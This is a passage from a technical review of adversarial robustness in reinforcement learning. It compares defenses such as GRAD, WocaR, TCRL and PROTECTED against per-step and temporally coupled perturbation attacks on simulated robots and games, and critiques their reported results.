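Virtual Double Oracle instead gives a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. This takes little computation, because a policy's total reward over all past rounds equals the number of rounds times its reward against the opponent's average mixture. For example, if the agent in the toy table had played A1 a third of the time on average over 1,000 rounds, two table entries are enough to calculate that V3 would have limited its average reward to 1,400.

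Suppose two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1, and the new policy's calculated weight is 3. The new probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the existing policies keep their ratio of two to one. Resetting the policies to equal probabilities would give each one 1/3.

After *T* rounds with a population of *k* policies, the exploitability is at most proportional to √(*k*/*T*), compared with √(*k* ln *k*/*T*) for a method that resets the weights. The extra factor, √(ln *k*), is about 2 for 100 policies. The bound covers only responses from within the population, and it assumes that new policies do not take over too much of the mixture too often. Because a new policy's calculated weight can be very large, a second version discounts the reconstructed history.

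Wang and colleagues tested both versions on payoff tables, poker and the card game Goofspiel. The discounted version could substantially reduce exploitability compared with equal resets. They did not test observation attacks. The method could still replace the solver in GRAD's second step, because it needs only the payoffs.

Another way to save time is to avoid training an attacker. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that alternating training doubles the number of steps needed, since the agent and the attacker must both learn by trial and error. It proves that, under a softened version of the per-step constraint, the strongest attacker's value function is the agent's own worst-case value function with the sign reversed, so the agent can work out the attacker's behavior from its own estimates. This relies on the constraint being per-step, because against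 a coupled attacker the value function would also need the last perturbation as an input.

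## How much do defenses tuned for independent perturbations lose?

WocaR and PA-ATLA, the strongest per-step defenses of 2021 and 2022, usually earn 2 to 13 per cent less under temporally coupled attacks than under per-step attacks. Almost all of the evidence comes from one research group. The extra loss is puzzling because every coupled attack also satisfies the per-step limits, so a perfect per-step attacker would do at least as much damage.

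### The GRAD experiments

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Humanoid has the largest observations, with 376 numbers, and its ε was 0.1. They set ε̄ to ε/5, with small adjustments on some robots. They trained each method with ten random seeds and reported the agent with the median score under attack. They then trained a new attacker from scratch against each finished agent and averaged the rewards over 100 episodes. An agent that had only learned to beat its training opponents would do badly against a new attacker.

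The main baselines are PA-ATLA and WocaR, which both assume the per-step model. PA-ATLA*, a control, trains like PA-ATLA except that its attacker is also constrained by ε̄. GRAD trains only against coupled attackers, so it is not exposed to per-step attacks before the test.

The final paper shows most of the results as bar charts, but the first version, *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), gives the numbers. The table gives average rewards under the strongest attacks on the agent's observations. It includes results for PA-ATLA and PA-ATLA* only under the kind of attack each trained on.

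| Task | PA-ATLA, per-step | WocaR, per-step | GRAD, per-step | PA-ATLA*, coupled | WocaR, coupled | GRAD, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,532 | 2,570 | 2,899 | 2,286 | 2,298 | 2,867 |
| Walker2d | 2,241 | 2,715 | 3,108 | 2,095 | 2,562 | 2,945 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,849 | 4,225 | 4,447 | 3,572 | 4,136 | 4,526 |
| Ant | 2,874 | 3,145 | 3,397 | 2,594 | 3,046 | 3,519 |
| Humanoid | 1,435 | 2,236 | 2,787 | 1,462 | 1,974 | 2,864 |

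WocaR earned less reward under the coupled attack than under the per-step attack on every robot. The loss was 11 per cent on Hopper, 6 on Walker2d, 2 on HalfCheetah, 3 on Ant and 12 on Humanoid, or about 7 per cent on average. These losses are small compared with the damage from the per-step attack itself, which cut WocaR's reward by 28 per cent on Hopper and 61 per cent on Humanoid relative to no attack.

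Liang and colleagues also found that on Humanoid, the WocaR and GRAD robots both kept their balance under per-step attacks, but the WocaR robot tended to fall to one side under coupled attacks. GRAD's reward changed little between the two kinds of attack, from 5 per cent lower under coupled attacks on Walker2d to 4 per cent higher on Ant.

Liang and colleagues write in the final version of their paper that GRAD performs 45 per cent better on average than the strongest baseline under coupled attacks. "Average" is probably a slip, since the first version said "up to 45%" and the table supports only that. GRAD leads by 45 per cent on Humanoid and by 9 to 25 per cent on the other robots, an average of 22 per cent.

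GRAD also leads by an average of 13 per cent under per-step attacks, although it never trained on them. More than half of its advantage therefore has no obvious connection to coupling.

### Are per-step defenses too cautious?

Liang and colleagues argue that agents sacrifice reward by preparing for sudden reversals, which they consider unrealistic. If so, an agent trained only on coupled attacks should earn more reward when it is not attacked. PA-ATLA and PA-ATLA* are a fair test because they differ only in the limit on their training attacker. Without an attack, PA-ATLA* earned 1 to 2 per cent more than PA-ATLA on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, and 2 to 3 per cent less on Walker2d and Humanoid, so the average difference was close to zero.

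GRAD shows no gain of this kind either. It earned 7 per cent less than WocaR on Hopper, 4 per cent less on Ant, 2 per cent more on HalfCheetah, and about the same on the other two robots. On these robots, the per-step model does not seem to make agents noticeably more cautious. At a larger ε, agents might have to give up more reward to guard against the wider range of attacks.

### Attacks on actions, and on both

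Liang and colleagues ran the same comparison for attackers that change the agent's actions by adding up to 0.2 to each scaled torque (0.15 on Ant and Humanoid). The first version of the paper also tested a mixed attacker, which chooses at each step whether to perturb the observation or the action. The table gives GRAD's percentage lead over the best baseline, calculated from that version's scores.

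| Task | Observations, per-step | Observations, coupled | Actions, per-step | Actions, coupled | Mixed, per-step | Mixed, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13 | 25 | 3 | 17 | 15 | 33 |
| Walker2d | 14 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Ant | 8 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Humanoid | 25 | 45 | 20 | 33 | 34 | 51 |
| Average | 13 | 22 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 22 |

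Coupling widens GRAD's average lead in all three settings, though Humanoid accounts for much of the averages. On Ant, the lead stays the same for action attacks and shrinks for mixed ones. In both versions of the paper, the text gives 10 per cent as the smallest lead under coupled mixed attacks, but the scores in the first version work out to 4 per cent on HalfCheetah and 6 per cent on Ant.

Coupling reduced WocaR's reward by an average of 6 per cent for action attacks and 4 per cent for mixed ones, similar to its losses under observation attacks. On HalfCheetah, WocaR did 5 per cent better against the coupled action attacker than against the per-step one. AR-PPO, an agent trained to withstand noisy actions, lost far more. Coupling cut its reward from 1,117 to 585 on Humanoid and from 1,120 to 679 on Ant. It was already weak under per-step attacks, so a slightly more effective attack could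 make the robot fall.

The final paper changes parts of this design. Its mixed attacker alters both the observation and the action at every step. For action attacks, the paper compares GRAD with WocaR and with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods designed to resist such attacks. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17 per cent under per-step action attacks and by 40 per cent under coupled action attacks.

Liang and colleagues also altered the robots' bodies, without an attacker, and compared GRAD with RNAC, a method for agents whose simulator differs from reality. With stiffer leg joints, GRAD's Hopper earned 2,692 and the better RNAC version 2,359. On Walker2d with stiffer foot joints, the scores were 4,204 and 4,129. Limiting the range of one of HalfCheetah's back motors greatly reduced every method's reward. GRAD's fell from 6,047 to 1,369 despite its training against attackers, and the better RNAC version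 earned 1,143.

### The attacker with a ten-step memory

The next table shows the scores against the attacker whose coupling constraint applies to the mean of its past ten perturbations, with the spread Liang and colleagues report.

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 ± 249 | 2,256 ± 332 | 2,869 ± 228 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 ± 258 | 2,619 ± 198 | 3,134 ± 251 | 20% |
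| HalfCheetah | 3,669 ± 312 | 4,228 ± 283 | 4,439 ± 287 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 ± 189 | 3,229 ± 178 | 3,617 ± 188 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 ± 232 | 2,017 ± 213 | 2,736 ± 269 | 36% |

GRAD's average lead under the ten-step rule is 19 per cent, close to its 22 per cent lead under the ordinary coupling bound. GRAD never trained against the ten-step rule, so its advantage does not depend on the exact form of the constraint.

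The spread appears to describe how much one agent's reward varies between episodes. If it covers 100 episodes, as elsewhere in the paper, chance variation is too small to explain even the gap on HalfCheetah. But the spread does not measure how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained the agents or the attackers, which could easily erase a 5 per cent lead.

### Setting the scores beside those of another paper

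The ten-step table doesn't include per-step attacks. Liu and colleagues, who built the defense that switches between policies, tested WocaR and PA-ATLA agents on four of the robots under per-step PA-AD attacks with the same ε. The next table compares these scores with WocaR's scores in the two time-structured tests.

| Task | Per-step, in Liu and colleagues | Per-step, in Liang and colleagues | Coupled | Ten-step rule | Ten-step rule against Liu and colleagues |
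|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,579 | 2,570 | 2,298 | 2,256 | −13% |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 2,715 | 2,562 | 2,619 | −4% |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,225 | 4,136 | 4,228 | −1% |
| Ant | 3,164 | 3,145 | 3,046 | 3,229 | +2% |

In the same comparison, PA-ATLA loses 7 per cent on Hopper, 5 on Walker2d, 4 on HalfCheetah and 10 on Ant. WocaR, the stronger defense, is barely affected on three of the four robots.

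Scores from different papers are risky to compare because the agents, attackers and number of test episodes may differ. Liu and colleagues, for example, averaged over 50 episodes instead of 100. Here, though, the two sets of per-step scores for WocaR agree to within about 1 per cent, much closer than independent training runs usually come. The groups share several authors and may have used the same trained agents or code, so the comparison is probably sound, but the second paper adds little independent confirmation.

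The choice of per-step attack matters more. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on Hopper, the learned attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021 was stronger than PA-AD, holding WocaR to 2,390 and PA-ATLA to 1,529. Relative to those scores, WocaR loses only 6 per cent under the ten-step rule, and PA-ATLA earns about 50 per cent more. A stronger per-step attack can therefore erase or reverse a "loss from coupling" of a few per cent.

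### Why did a freer attacker do less damage?

The puzzle is clearest in a test where Liang and colleagues varied only the coupling bound. They trained attackers with ε̄ set to 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 and measured the agents' reward. WocaR's reward was lowest at 0.02 and rose again as the bound loosened, while GRAD's stayed about the same.

A looser bound can never weaken the best possible attacker. WocaR's curve is consistent with this between 0.01 and 0.02, where loosening the bound made the attack stronger. Beyond 0.02, looser bounds gave weaker attacks, so the researchers must not have trained those attackers well enough, or long enough, to find the stronger attacks available to them.

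Liang and colleagues explain this by the size of the search. A tighter limit leaves fewer perturbations to try at each step, so the attacker finds a good sequence sooner if one exists within the limit. For example, suppose the attacker perturbs a single number and can choose only multiples of ε/5 between −ε and +ε, which makes eleven levels. Over ten steps, a per-step attacker has 11¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 26 billion. An attacker with ε̄ = ε/5 can only stay at its present level or move one level up or down, so it has at most 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

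The way a learning attacker explores probably makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning usually explores by adding random variation to each choice separately. A per-step attacker that does this sends mostly flicker, and a heavy robot body smooths out much of its effect, like the position controller with *k* = 0.5 in the earlier example. The attacker therefore gets little reward and little indication of what to try next. A coupled attacker with ε̄ = ε/5 that has reached +ε must keep pushing the same way for the next four steps, whereas an attacker that chose the sign by coin toss at each step would do so only one time in sixteen. Even poor exploration under the coupling bound therefore produces the sustained pushes that make a robot fall.

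This explanation has two limits. PA-AD searches over directions in which to push the agent's action, and Hopper's actions have only three dimensions, so the count above exaggerates the difficulty of the search. A coupling bound also helps the search only when good attacks change slowly. Against an agent like the braking controller, whose worst errors are abrupt, the bound would keep the search from finding the best attacks.

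### What this means for published robustness scores

A published robustness score is the reward an agent kept against the attackers trained to test it, so it is an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case reward. A coupled attack satisfies the per-step constraints, so the reward under it is also an upper bound on the per-step worst case. If the coupled score is lower than the per-step score, the per-step score was too optimistic.

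In the first version of the GRAD paper, which compared five robots under three kinds of attack, coupled attackers lowered WocaR's score more than per-step attackers did in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and GRAD's score in four. Coupled attackers thus found weaknesses in WocaR that per-step attackers had missed, but few in GRAD, which had already trained against similar opponents. If we take the lower of the two scores as the best estimate of each agent's per-step worst case, GRAD's average lead under observation attacks is 20 per cent, rather than the 13 per cent calculated from the per-step scores alone.

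A coupled attacker is therefore a useful test even for someone who accepts the per-step model, because it needs no more access to the agent than the per-step version of PA-AD and sometimes finds a stronger attack.

The per-step scores can be wrong by far more than a few per cent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* retests several defenses with attackers trained by PPO and SAC. The attacks, PA-AD and the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues, use the ordinary per-step model and the usual ε. Each score is the median agent's average over 20 episodes.

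| Agent and task | Zhang's attack, PPO | Zhang's attack, SAC | PA-AD, PPO | PA-AD, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA regularizer, Walker2d | 4,101 | 293 | 3,967 | 281 |
| WocaR, Ant | 1,526 | 2,847 | 896 | −637 |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 2,630 | 1,895 | 2,643 | 1,566 |
| WocaR, Hopper | 1,615 | 2,477 | 3,039 | 2,786 |
| PA-ATLA, Hopper | 1,020 | 2,739 | 1,530 | 3,088 |

The agent in the first row earned 4,323 without an attack and would have seemed almost immune if tested only with PPO-trained attackers. SAC-trained attackers reduced its score by 93 per cent. Its scores under these attackers had a standard deviation of about 900 across episodes, so the robot probably fell almost at once in nineteen of the twenty episodes and walked normally in the other.

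Neither SAC nor PPO reliably trains the stronger attacker. SAC found the stronger attacks on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but on Hopper the PPO-trained version of Zhang's attack was the strongest of the four against both defenses. Only a varied set of attackers comes near the worst case, so Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each agent.

WocaR's score of −637 on Ant is also far below the scores Liang and colleagues report, which are 3,145 under their per-step attack and 3,046 under their coupled one. The WocaR agents in the two papers come from separate training runs, so the attackers may not explain the whole gap. Still, coupling lowers the score by only about 100 points in Liang and colleagues' experiment, while scores differ by nearly 3,800 between the two papers. Losses of 2 to 12 per cent are too small to rank the two threat models when any one score is this uncertain.

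The same caution applies to GRAD, because its attackers all learned with PPO and Liang and colleagues do not report a test with SAC. GRAD's flat curve in the ε̄ test could mean that the agent has no weakness for a less constrained attacker to exploit, or that the attackers were too poorly trained to find one.

### Other explanations for GRAD's lead

GRAD trained for up to 20 million steps and the ATLA baselines for at most 10 million, so extra training may explain part of GRAD's lead. But more training doesn't clearly help PA-ATLA. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* trains it for 10 million steps on the smaller robots and 20 million on Ant, and reports lowest scores of 1,020 on Hopper, 1,625 on Walker2d, 3,235 on HalfCheetah and 2,700 on Ant. All are below the PA-ATLA scores that Liang and colleagues report for per-step attacks. The *Off-Policy* tests used a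 wider range of attackers, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

Yongyuan Liang, Yanchao Sun, Ruijie Zheng and Furong Huang co-wrote the papers that introduced GRAD, WocaR, PA-AD and PA-ATLA. They know how to run their own baselines, so careless mistakes are less likely. But they judge every agent mainly by their own attack, PA-AD, so a weakness that PA-AD tends not to find would not show up in any of these comparisons.

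The PA-ATLA* control tests whether GRAD wins simply because it trained on the kind of attack used in the test. PA-ATLA* also trained on coupled attacks, yet WocaR, which did not, beat it on all five robots, by only 12 points on Hopper but by 35 per cent on Humanoid. Training on coupled attacks is therefore not enough by itself when the agent trains against one attacker at a time.

Ant is a partial exception. Under coupled action attacks, the version of ATLA trained on such attacks scored 3,382 and WocaR scored 3,260. Under coupled mixed attacks, the corresponding scores were 3,145 and 2,887. GRAD's lead on Ant was only 7 and 6 per cent in these two tests, so ordinary alternating training against coupled attacks gave most of the benefit there.

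The comparisons do not include a GRAD agent trained for the same number of steps against per-step attackers. If this agent did as well as the original GRAD agent under coupled attacks, the population of opponents would explain the result. If it did much worse, the time structure of the training attacks would matter as well. WocaR cannot serve as this comparison because it trains without an attacker.

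### An attack that learns from past perturbations

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* introduces AAT, an attack that uses a transformer (the type of network used in language models) to generate each perturbation from the earlier states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes this history in windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps, so that each perturbation can respond to the last few steps and still fit a longer plan.

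AAT learns from 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler methods attacked the agent. Many of those attacks were poor, so a second part of the system estimates how much more harm each perturbation did than was typical for that state, and AAT favors the more harmful ones. Each perturbation must stay within a Euclidean length of 1.5 on the Atari games and simulated robots, or 2.0 in a football simulation, but there is no separate limit on how much it can change from one step to the next. AAT is thus a per-step attack whose perturbations are related because one network plans them together.

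In the Atari game Breakout, four undefended agents scored between 356 and 427 without an attack. AAT reduced all their scores to between 6 and 8. The best rival attack did about as well against two of the agents but left the other two with 25 and 34 points. Over all experiments, AAT's reported advantage over earlier attacks that learn from reward was about 3 per cent.

They also tested defended agents in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The table shows their results averaged over four learning algorithms. The AdvRL-GAN attack uses an image generator, and the equilibrium defense is the one McMahan and colleagues derived from game theory.

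| Defense | No attack | PA-AD | AdvRL-GAN | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.7 | −5.9 | −4.3 | −9.6 |
| SA regularizer | 19.5 | −2.9 | −3.3 | −5.6 |
| Equilibrium defense | 18.8 | −6.4 | −7.7 | −7.7 |

AAT was the strongest attack in 8 of the 12 combinations of defense and algorithm. Against the SA regularizer, a per-step defense, PA-AD took away about 22 points and AAT about 25, so the history-aware attack did roughly 12 per cent more damage. That is close to the largest losses Liang and colleagues found for WocaR, although the game, the norm and the defense all differ. Against the equilibrium defense, AAT had no advantage over AdvRL-GAN on average.

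The researchers credit the gains to the correlation between successive perturbations, but their evidence is indirect. AAT also differs from competing methods in its training data and its emphasis on harmful examples. Its three windows did better than ordinary attention, but ordinary attention also reads the past, and none of the tests they describe removes the history altogether.

The Atari agents act on the last four frames, which together count as the current state, so a perfect per-step attacker needs no memory against them. Where AAT beats PA-AD, PA-AD must therefore have fallen short of the best possible per-step attack. In the Breakout test, PA-AD even did less damage to all four agents than FGSM, a simple attack that takes one gradient step per frame. AAT's success is thus more evidence that researchers have underestimated what per-step attackers can do.

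### Has anyone repeated the GRAD results?

No independent group appears to have retested GRAD itself under coupled attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* covers WocaR and PA-ATLA but uses only per-step attackers. The AAT experiments include neither WocaR nor GRAD. *TCRL* uses a coupled attack, but its bound adapts to the size of the perturbations. The closest outside check is the Freeway test by Sun, Liu and colleagues, where coupling PA-AD's perturbations lowered a defended agent's score by less than 2 per cent.

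The tests also leave out the best current per-step defenses. Liang and colleagues' baselines date from 2021 and 2022, before BAR-PPO and the RaC methods, and scores in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* suggest how much the field has progressed. On Walker2d, its SAC agent with the SA regularizer earned at least 5,180 under every per-step attack, while GRAD earned 3,108 in Liang and colleagues' per-step test. On Hopper, even an undefended SAC agent earned at least 2,979, slightly more than GRAD's 2,899. The attackers in the two papers differ, so these scores don't show that SAC agents are more robust than GRAD. It is unknown whether the SAC agents would also withstand a coupled attacker.

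## What other defenses address attacks structured in time?

GRAD trains an agent against a growing population of coupled attacks. TCRL is meant for agents that must stay safe as well as earn reward, and it estimates how much harm an attacker could do instead of training one. PROTECTED trains a few different policies, then shifts between them according to how well each has done so far.

### An agent with a safety limit

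In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent collects a reward *r* and a cost *c*, and must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a threshold η. A simulated car might earn reward for speed and incur a cost whenever it crosses a boundary. A false reading can then slow the car down or send it over the boundary.

One way to prepare the agent is to train it alongside an attacker that tries to raise its cost. *TCRL* argues that an agent trained this way may still fail against a different attacker, so the method learns a worst-case cost directly. Its operator is

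$$\Gamma Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q_c(s',a')\Bigr]$$

*Q*_c(*s*,*a*) estimates the total cost that follows action *a* in state *s*, and Ω(*s′*,π) contains every action that the policy would take on some reading within ε of *s′*. The maximum corresponds to an attacker who always triggers the most costly of these actions. The construction is the same as WocaR's, including the slightly enlarged set of actions, except that cost replaces reward and a maximum replaces the minimum.

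### Where the coupling drops out

In this operator, the set Ω(*s′*,π) depends only on the true state, the policy and ε, not on the coupling bound ε̄, so the attacker may use any perturbation of size ε at every step. An operator that used the coupling would also need the last perturbation as an input, and would take the maximum only over observations that the coupling allows after it. Although *TCRL* describes its estimate as the worst case under temporally coupled attacks, its theorem covers all attacks of radius ε.

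The estimate is a per-step defense, but it can still protect an agent against coupled attacks because the per-step model includes all of them. It may be more conservative than necessary.

The formula printed for training has a second problem. The network learns to match a target, which should be the right-hand side of the operator. Both versions of the paper print the target with a minimum:

$$c_t+\gamma\min_{a'\in\Omega(s_{t+1},\pi)}Q_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

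Suppose false readings in the next state could make the car either brake, with an expected future cost of 2, or drift towards the boundary, with a future cost of 30. If the current cost is 0 and γ = 0.99, the operator gives 29.7 and the printed target gives 1.98. With a threshold of 5, only the first estimate indicates danger. The printed method takes a maximum only when it computes the final value of a state, so it assumes an attacker that maximizes cost for one step and minimizes it from then on.

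The minimum would be correct for a reward, so it may be a leftover from WocaR. The proof in the long version also uses a minimum and has a reward where the cost should be. Its conclusion that repeatedly applying the operator converges to a single solution also holds for a maximum. The cost term did lower costs, so the experiments may well have used the right formula, but the text does not confirm this.

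### Two limits on the reward sequence

TCRL adds two constraints on the rewards the agent receives. The first limits how strongly the current reward correlates with earlier ones in a window of *w* steps:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{w}\frac{w-l+1}{w^2}\,\bigl|\phi(r_t,r_{t-l})\bigr|\le\epsilon_{\text{corr}}$$

The function φ is the correlation, between −1 and 1, of the current reward with the reward *l* steps earlier. The fraction gives the most weight to short lags, with a lag of one step counting *w* times as much as a lag of *w* steps.

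The stated purpose of penalizing correlated rewards is to stop an attacker from learning the reward function from past rewards. The attacker in the experiments doesn't need to do this, because it reads the agent's own estimates of future reward and cost. The penalty might still help by favoring quick recovery, though the experiments don't test this. An agent that recovers quickly after a bad step has less correlated rewards than one that keeps doing badly.

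The second constraint concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. TCRL sorts the rewards in the window into *N* equal intervals, calculates the share *p*ᵢ in each, and limits how fast the entropy may change:

$$H_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad |H_t-H_{t-1}|\le\epsilon_{\text{ent}}$$

If all ten rewards in a ten-step window fall in one interval, the entropy is 0. If the next reward falls in another interval, the entropy rises to about 0.33. A tight limit on the entropy therefore penalizes a sudden fall or jump in reward.

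*TCRL* says that this term keeps the reward unpredictable, but the term limits only the change in entropy, not its level. An agent that earns the same reward at every step satisfies the constraint perfectly because the entropy stays at zero, yet its reward is completely predictable.

During training, each of the three constraints (on worst-case cost, correlation and entropy) has a weight that rises while the agent violates that constraint and falls otherwise.

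### What TCRL achieved on four tasks

The tests used two simulated robots (a ball and a car) and two tasks. In Circle, the robot follows a circular path and must stay out of a hazard zone. In Run, it moves fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. The main attacker, Worst-TC, tries to lower reward and raise cost at once, using perturbations that may grow over time.

All agents use PPOL, a version of PPO for constrained tasks. The three baselines are plain PPOL, PPOL trained with random noise, and ADV-PPOL, which trains against an attacker that maximizes cost. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost under Worst-TC, over 50 episodes and ten random seeds.

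| Task | PPOL | PPOL with noise | ADV-PPOL | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 631; 75.4 | 600; 72.8 | 522; 25.3 | 709; 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 1,058; 241.5 | 1,044; 140.4 | 962; 29.3 | 1,155; 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 151; 2.7 | 150; 38.4 | 116; 2.8 | 177; 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 684; 30.8 | 670; 34.5 | 598; 0.36 | 900; 0.18 |

TCRL had the lowest cost and the highest reward in every row. The long version reports a cost reduction of up to 190.77 times and a reward up to 1.34 times as high. Both figures match a comparison with the noise-trained agent on Car-Run, where the cost fell from 34.52 to 0.18. The difference, 34.34, is 190.8 times the remaining cost. Against ADV-PPOL, the strongest baseline on that task, the cost fell only from 0.36 to 0.18, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of either score. On Car-Circle, even plain PPOL had almost the same cost as TCRL. The two Ball tasks are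 better evidence, because TCRL's cost was below 4 while every baseline's was above 25.

The attacker was too weak to show TCRL's worst-case performance. The next table compares TCRL's reward with and without the attack. The last two columns give the highest cost under any of the paper's four attacks.

| Task | TCRL's reward, no attack | TCRL's reward, Worst-TC | TCRL's highest cost | ADV-PPOL's highest cost |
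|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669 | 709 | 15.6 | 25.3 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 6.6 | 29.3 |
| Car-Circle | 161 | 177 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Car-Run | 760 | 900 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The TCRL agent earned more reward under the Worst-TC attack than without an attack on all four tasks. *TCRL* attributes this to the agent's caution in normal conditions, which helps it under attack. But Worst-TC chooses perturbations to minimize the agent's reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is below 1. The attack raised reward by 17 to 140 points and cost by at most 3.8 points, so this quantity would have been lower if the attack had left the readings unchanged.

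TCRL's highest costs all came from a per-step attacker that maximizes cost. ADV-PPOL, which was trained against the same kind of attack, had a lower cost than TCRL against that attacker on every task. Over all four attacks, TCRL was safer on the Ball tasks and ADV-PPOL was safer on the Car tasks. The "coupled" attacker may not have been coupled, since the published algorithm limits the size of each perturbation without comparing it with the previous one.

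Without its worst-case cost term, TCRL's cost under Worst-TC rose to 17.5 on Ball-Circle, 27.6 on Ball-Run, 4.8 on Car-Circle and 20.5 on Car-Run. Without its two reward constraints, the agent earned between 51 and 155 points less, but its cost fell to zero on Ball-Circle and Car-Run. TCRL's safety therefore comes from the worst-case cost term, which estimates cost at each step. The reward constraints, which target time structure, mainly raise reward and sometimes slightly reduce safety.

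### Regret as the goal

TCRL, like GRAD, produces a strategy that stays fixed after training. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed strategy built for the worst case gives up reward whenever the attack is weak or absent. Weak attacks may be common, because an attacker first has to get past protected sensors, and strong attacks are hard to learn. Their defense, PROTECTED, aims for low *regret* over a series of *T* episodes:

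$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J(\pi,\nu_t)-J(\pi_t,\nu_t)\bigr]$$

*J*(π,ν) is the average return of policy π against attacker ν. In episode *t*, the agent plays π_t and the attacker plays ν_t, which may change between episodes. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the single policy that turned out best overall in every episode.

An agent can have low regret without keeping up with every change in the attack. In the earlier robot example, policy A1 earns 3,000 when the reported height drifts upwards and 1,000 when it drifts downwards, while A2 earns 1,500 and 2,500. Suppose the attacker pushes upwards for 500 episodes and then downwards for 500. Either policy alone averages 2,000, so an agent that always plays A1 has zero regret. An agent that switched policies when the drift reversed would have averaged 2,750.

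### Why the agent can't learn against everything

Ideally, regret would compare the agent with every possible policy. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret by this measure within a reasonable number of episodes. Specifically, no algorithm can guarantee regret below *T*^α times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, for any α < 1.

Their example works like a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state and must choose the right one of two actions at every step to stay there. One mistake puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. It earns a reward of 1 only if it ends the episode in the good state. The attacker shows it the same meaningless third state at every step, so the agent can't tell whether it has made a mistake until the episode ends. If the right action can vary from step to step, a 20-step episode has about a million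 possible combinations, and the agent may have to try half of them.

An agent that had learned the combination in ordinary training could repeat it without relying on its observations, so the example applies to agents that must learn while under attack. Liu and colleagues note that their attacker makes the agent confuse states that behave very differently. They leave open whether the impossibility result applies when ε is small and nearby states behave alike, as they often do in robots.

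### A bandit over a few policies

PROTECTED avoids the problem by choosing from a small set of *K* policies trained in advance. The choice is an adversarial bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines whose payouts may change at any time. The agent uses an algorithm called EXP3:

1. Give all *K* policies the same probability.
2. Before each episode, draw a policy at random according to these probabilities, and play it for the whole episode.
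3. Divide the episode's reward by the probability of the chosen policy, and add the result to that policy's running total. The other totals stay the same.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to exp(η × total), where η is a step size, and return to step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for how often the agent tries each policy. If a policy has a probability of 0.2 and earns 3,000, the algorithm adds 15,000 to its total, but only in about one episode out of five. The total therefore grows by 3,000 per episode on average, as if the agent had played the policy every time. The agent updates only *K* numbers and does not retrain any network.

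If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has *H* steps, the average regret per episode, relative to the best policy in the set, is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

For *K* = 5 and *T* = 800, the values in the experiments, this bound is about 0.2*H*, where *H* is the highest possible return. Reducing it to 0.05*H* takes 16 times as many episodes, or 12,800. For Hopper, whose full episodes last eight seconds, 800 episodes take 1.8 hours and 12,800 take 28 hours. The bound is pessimistic, since the agent usually found its best policy within 800 episodes in the experiments. However, it gives almost no assurance about the first few dozen episodes.

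### Which policies to prepare

The guarantee is only useful if the set contains a good policy for any attack the agent faces. Liu and colleagues define the set's *gap* as the most by which the best possible policy outperforms the best policy in the set, across all attackers. The agent's average regret relative to all policies is at most the bandit's bound plus this gap. A larger set can reduce the gap but makes the bandit slower.

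To keep the set small, the defense leaves out *dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the two-policy example, a third policy that earned 2,000 against upward drift and 1,500 against downward drift would be dominated, because tossing a coin between A1 and A2 earns 2,250 and 1,750 on average, respectively.

PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time, each time searching for the policy that most outperforms every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker. In practice, it trains a new agent together with an attacker that looks for perturbations under which the new agent does well and the best existing policy does badly. GRAD's attackers, by contrast, always try to hurt the agent as much as possible. Liu and colleagues prove that PROTECTED's process reaches any chosen gap above zero after finitely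 many policies, if each search finds the true optimum.

The number of policies may be large. In one example with two states and two actions, the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 at each step for matching its action to the state. At each step, the attacker reports either the true state or the other one, so a ten-step episode allows 1,024 patterns of true and false reports. For any set of fewer than 1,024 policies, the gap is at least a quarter of one step's reward.

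That result matters less in practice than it seems to, because a quarter of one step's reward is only 2.5 per cent of the highest possible return here. It also depends on an attacker that can change its rule at every step. If the attacker had to keep one rule for the whole episode, two policies would be enough, one for true reports and one for swapped ones. Persistent errors can therefore make it much easier to prepare policies in advance.

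### Scores with five policies

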